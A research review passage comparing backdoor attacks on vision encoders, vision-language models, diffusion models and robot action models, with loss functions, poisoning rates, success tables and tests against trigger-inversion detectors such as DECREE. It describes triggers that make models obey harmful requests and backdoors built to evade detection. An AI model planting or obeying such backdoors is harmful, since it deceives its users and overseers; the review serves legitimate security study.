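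Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, describe BadVision, which puts the backdoor in the encoder alone. The attacker has a copy of the clean encoder, 5,000 ordinary photographs and a target image, such as a picture of a cat. She doesn't need to know which language model will use the encoder. With h₀(x) for the clean encoder's features and x* for the target image, she first looks for a single trigger δ that

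minimises −average of cos(h₀(x + δ), h₀(x*)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The attacker keeps the encoder frozen and improves the trigger by clipped gradient steps, as in Narcissus, but aims to match one picture's features instead of raising the score of a class.

She then fixes the trigger and fine-tunes the encoder. With h(x) for its new features, the main part of the loss is

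−average of [ cos(h(x + δ), h₀(x*)) + cos(h(x), h₀(x)) ]

The first term makes triggered images resemble the target, and the second keeps the features of clean images close to their original values. Another term is meant to make the backdoor harder to detect. The trigger already moves the features towards the target before fine-tuning, so the weights should need to change less.

Liu and Zhang tested two widely used encoders, CLIP and EVA, inside the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They counted an attack as successful if the model's caption mentioned the main content of the target image. The table shows the average ASR, in per cent, over five sets of photographs.

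| Attack | CLIP with LLaVA-1.5 | EVA with MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation, clean encoder | 25 | 2 |
| White square (BadEncoder) | 2.2 | 99.4 |
| BadVision | 100 | 98.8 |

The universal perturbation has the same budget as BadVision's trigger, so the first row is close to a clean-model control. If the two patterns are about equally strong, fine-tuning accounts for about 75 points of BadVision's ASR on CLIP and 97 on EVA. The perturbation's results are puzzling, though, because 53% of LLaVA's captions on one set of photographs mentioned the target, yet LLaVA's caption score on that benchmark fell only from 83.2 to 81.0.

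The comparison with the white square is less informative. On EVA, the square works as well as the optimised trigger. On CLIP, BadEncoder's fine-tuning ruined the encoder, and LLaVA's score for captioning clean photographs fell from 91.2 to 3.5, which looks like a failed training run rather than a limitation of patches. The square is also large, because Liu and Zhang gave it the same L1 norm as their trigger. If turning pixels white changes their values by half the range on average, the square can cover about 6% of the picture, compared with 0.9% for a nine-pixel patch on CIFAR-10.

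A test within BadVision gives better evidence that optimising the trigger helps. On CLIP, the similarity between triggered images and the target after fine-tuning was 0.66 with an unoptimised trigger and 0.81 with the optimised one, or 0.85 when the full loss was also used.

The damage goes beyond captions. Liu and Zhang report an average relative error of 77.6% for LLaVA on triggered images across eight benchmarks, but the relative drops in their detailed scores average about 86%. The same calculation gives about 45% for MiniGPT-4, so the headline figure doesn't describe both systems. LLaVA's drops are smallest on the two question-answering benchmarks, where it still got about 35% right, partly because it could guess the answers to yes-or-no questions. Without the trigger, LLaVA lost less than five points on every benchmark.

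The backdoor also worked every time in a larger version of LLaVA that used the same encoder, with no further training by the attacker. When the researchers fine-tuned the CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean photographs, the ASR was still about 94%. Sharing an encoder can therefore spread a backdoor, but the attacker must control the encoder's training. In a separate test, two earlier attacks that only poison the training data raised the similarity to the target by at most about 0.03.

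Liu and Zhang looked for the backdoor with DECREE, a form of trigger inversion that needs no classes. It searches for a small pattern that makes the encoder produce nearly the same features for different images, and flags the encoder if the pattern's L1 norm is below 10% of the largest possible value. DECREE flagged both the CLIP and EVA encoders when the trigger was a white square, but it missed BadVision, which scored 22.0% on CLIP and 49.8% on EVA. A clean CLIP encoder scored 22.3%.

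The faint trigger doesn't explain this result. Without the term meant to hinder detection, the optimised trigger scored 5.1%, and DECREE would have flagged it. A backdoor with an unoptimised trigger scored 18.1%, but it was also weaker. These scores support Tajalli and colleagues' argument that a small change to the pixels doesn't guarantee a small footprint in the model.

All of these tests were digital. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that the changes images undergo as they spread online may destroy the trigger, and leave that problem open. Their trigger doesn't use expectation over transformation, which is an obvious remedy to try.

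### Patches, blends and words under one protocol

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), an independent benchmark, compares triggers on LLaVA-1.5 and another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. In the main tests, the attacker supplies only data. The victim fine-tunes the language model and the connecting network on 20,000 clean examples plus the poisoned ones, but keeps the image encoder frozen.

The patch is a 30×30 square of random noise, placed at a different position in each image. The blended trigger is a Hello Kitty picture blended into the image at a ratio of 0.2. The sinusoidal trigger covers the whole image with waves of amplitude 40/255. None of these three image triggers is optimised. The text trigger is the made-up word "BadMagic" in the user's question.

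The table shows the ASR on LLaVA, in per cent, for five goals. The first figure is for 200 poisoned examples (about 1%) and the second for 1,000 (about 5%). The figures for the word cover only the 1% rate.

| Trigger | Refuse to answer | Add a fixed phrase | Obey harmful requests | Call a car a banana | Describe the *Mona Lisa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0 / 99.0 | 0 / 98.3 | 32.3 / 99.7 | 17.1 / 71.7 | 0.6 / 65.4 |
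| Blended picture | 97.3 / 99.4 | 93.5 / 97.3 | 95.4 / 96.4 | 70.2 / 77.8 | 93.8 / 98.1 |
| Waves | 0 / 98.8 | 0 / 99.8 | 31.0 / 66.1 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 8.6 / 92.3 |
| Word | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 73.0 | 98.4 |

The patch fails at 1% poisoning. Even on harmful requests, the model obeyed 32.3% with the trigger, little more than the 26.1% it obeyed without it. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests on small classifiers, the patch beat the blended picture on all four datasets at 0.3% poisoning. Here the blended picture beats the patch, by more than 90 points for three of the five goals. The patch's advantage at low poisoning rates therefore doesn't carry over to this set-up.

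*BackdoorVLM* attributes the difference to the area covered, since a model can respond to part of a blended picture. But the waves also cover the whole image, and they fail at 1% too. The patch's changing position probably makes it harder to learn than a fixed patch. The frozen encoder may also matter, because the model can't learn to detect the patch there and has to use the encoder's existing features. In another test with the patch at 5%, fine-tuning only the encoder gave an ASR of 85.6% for the *Mona Lisa*, compared with 59.5% for fine-tuning the language model and the connecting network.

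Single-word triggers beat visual triggers by a wide margin on Qwen. At 1%, the blended picture's ASR ranged from 29.9% to 72.2%, while the word trigger reached 99% or more for every goal except turning cars into bananas, where it reached 77.5%. But a whole-sentence trigger reached only 18.2% for that goal, half the blended picture's rate.

When an attack combined a word with an image trigger, the models mostly learned the word. In one such attack on LLaVA, for the *Mona Lisa* goal, the word alone worked 97.0% of the time and the optimised patch alone 8.8%. An unoptimised patch never worked alone, so optimisation may have helped slightly, but on Qwen the optimised patch alone worked only 0.7% of the time. An attacker who can edit the user's question therefore has little reason to add an image trigger, but one who controls only a poster or a photograph can't add a word to the question.

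*BackdoorVLM* also tested BadVision with the *Mona Lisa* as the target. BadVision's ASR was 52.7%, well below both the 85.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of the encoder with a patch and the near-perfect results that Liu and Zhang report. This would be strong evidence against the optimised trigger, but it is unclear whether the test used it. *BackdoorVLM* specifies the noise patch for all methods in the comparison, but also reports using BadVision's official code and settings. The 52.7% may therefore measure BadVision's fine-tuning with the noise patch instead of its own trigger.

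### Triggers in the noise of a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. In the attacks compared here, the trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise, which makes the model generate a picture the attacker chose, such as a fedora hat. The model still generates ordinary pictures when the trigger is absent.

Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, optimise the trigger on the clean model before planting the backdoor, much as BadVision does with an encoder. With z for the starting noise and x* for the target picture, they look for a pattern δ that

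minimises the average of ‖a(t)x* + b(t)z − M(z + δ, t)‖₂²

M(z + δ, t) is the unfinished picture that the frozen model has at step t when it starts from triggered noise. a(t)x* + b(t)z is the target picture with the noise appropriate to step t. The average is over random noise and steps, so the search favours a pattern that moves the whole denoising process towards the hat.

They limit each entry of δ to 0.15 and allow at most a fifth of the entries to be nonzero. That limit is small relative to the starting noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, but it isn't comparable with a budget of 16/255 on a photograph. People have little reason to inspect random noise, so faintness here mainly affects detection by software.

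The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The stop sign is a fixed, visible trigger. The UIBDiffusion trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker optimises on a classifier instead of a diffusion model.

| Poisoning rate | Stop sign | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| 2% | 1 | 2 | 94 |
| 5% | 38 | 16 | 98 |
| 10% | 96 | 74 | 99 |

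TooBad works most of the time with only 0.2% of the training images poisoned, or about 100 of 50,000. Narcissus has a similar advantage when few images are poisoned. But UIBDiffusion did worse than the stop sign at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, so optimisation seems to help only if the attacker uses a suitable model and objective. TooBad also adds its trigger to the poisoned images differently from the stop-sign attack, which could explain some of the gap between them.

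The low poisoning rate is less useful to the attacker in this study than it would be to a data supplier, because she fine-tunes the model herself with a special training procedure before publishing it and can poison as many images as she likes. Speed is a clearer benefit for her. Optimising the trigger took about five minutes, and at 5% poisoning the ASR was close to 100% after three to five epochs, while the other two attacks needed at least 30.

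TooBad's trigger, like Narcissus's, is meant to affect a clean model, so part of its attack success rate could come from a weakness the model already had. That part is probably small, because Truong and Le tried poisoning rates down to 0.1% and describe the attack as starting to work at 0.2%. The pattern evidently produces few hats without poisoning.

TooBad also outperformed the stop sign on photographs of faces, reaching 98% at 5% poisoning compared with 32%. Score-based models, a related kind of generator, were much harder to attack. TooBad needed 25% poisoning to reach 69% and 50% to reach 98%, while both other attacks failed completely below 50%.

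Three trigger-inversion defences for diffusion models had accuracies of 32%, 91% and 100% on the stop-sign backdoor. None of them detected UIBDiffusion or TooBad, though the attack's own developers ran these tests. Neural Cleanse similarly missed faint triggers in classifiers.

### Robots that see the trigger through a camera

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared backdoors in three such models, OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π₀-fast, mostly in a simulator. They also tested two backdoors on a real robotic arm, using only π₀-fast. Their own attack, BackdoorVLA, had a poisoning rate of 4%.

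The simulator results below are averages over the three models and four sets of tasks, in per cent.

| Attack and trigger | Attacker's goal | Setting | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, pixel patch | The task fails | Simulator | 99.4 |
| BadVLA, red mug | The task fails | Simulator | 98.3 |
| TabVLA, red dot | The gripper opens | Simulator | 88.3 |
| BackdoorVLA, popcorn container | The arm carries out a chosen task | Simulator | 46.2 |
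| TabVLA, blue cube | The gripper opens | Real arm | 20.0 |
| BackdoorVLA, blue cube and a phrase | The arm carries out a chosen task | Real arm | 50.0 |

BadVLA's figures overstate the trigger's effect because they count every failed task as a success for the trigger, and these robots often fail without one. In the BackdoorVLA tests, for example, SpatialVLA completed only 14% to 23% of the hardest set of tasks when no trigger was present. If the version of SpatialVLA tested in BadVLA was no better, a trigger that did nothing would score around 80% on those tasks.

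BackdoorVLA is a stricter test because a robot that performs badly doesn't carry out the attacker's task by accident. Its visual trigger was unreliable. On OpenVLA, the popcorn container used as a trigger worked 98.9% of the time on one set of tasks and 5.3% on another. A phrase in the instruction worked better, with an average attack success rate of 66.7% across the three models. Adding the object to the phrase lowered the average to 58.4%.

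TabVLA was the only backdoor with a purely visual trigger tested on the real arm, where its success rate was 20%. In the simulator, the same method reached 94% on π₀-fast with a red dot. The trigger and the tasks also changed, so the camera may not explain the whole drop. BackdoorVLA reached 50%, but its trigger also used the phrase. Its robot completed only 60% of ordinary tasks, so poor general performance may also have limited the backdoor. The red mug could be a physical object, but Li and colleagues tested it only in the simulator.

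All of these triggers are visible. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested a bounded perturbation on SmolVLA, a smaller robot model. Two checkerboard-like noise patterns cover every camera frame, each limited to 16/255, with a combined limit of 32/255. A random seed generates each pattern, and the attacker searches for suitable seeds instead of adjusting the pixels by gradient descent. The backdoor is supposed to activate only when the robot's reported joint positions are also changed slightly.

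With 20% of the demonstrations poisoned, the complete trigger had an ASR of 79% on a cube-sorting dataset, and a partial trigger never worked. On a pick-and-place dataset, the complete trigger worked 43% of the time and a partial one 46%, so the model evidently hadn't learned to require both halves. An earlier attack that changed only the joint positions reached 86% and 74% on the same datasets. The bounded pattern doesn't appear to make the backdoor more effective, though it may make it more selective.

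Syeda and Elmahallawy calculated these rates on 100 recorded frames, adding the pattern after the camera had captured them. The results therefore don't show whether a pattern this faint would still work if the camera had to capture it.
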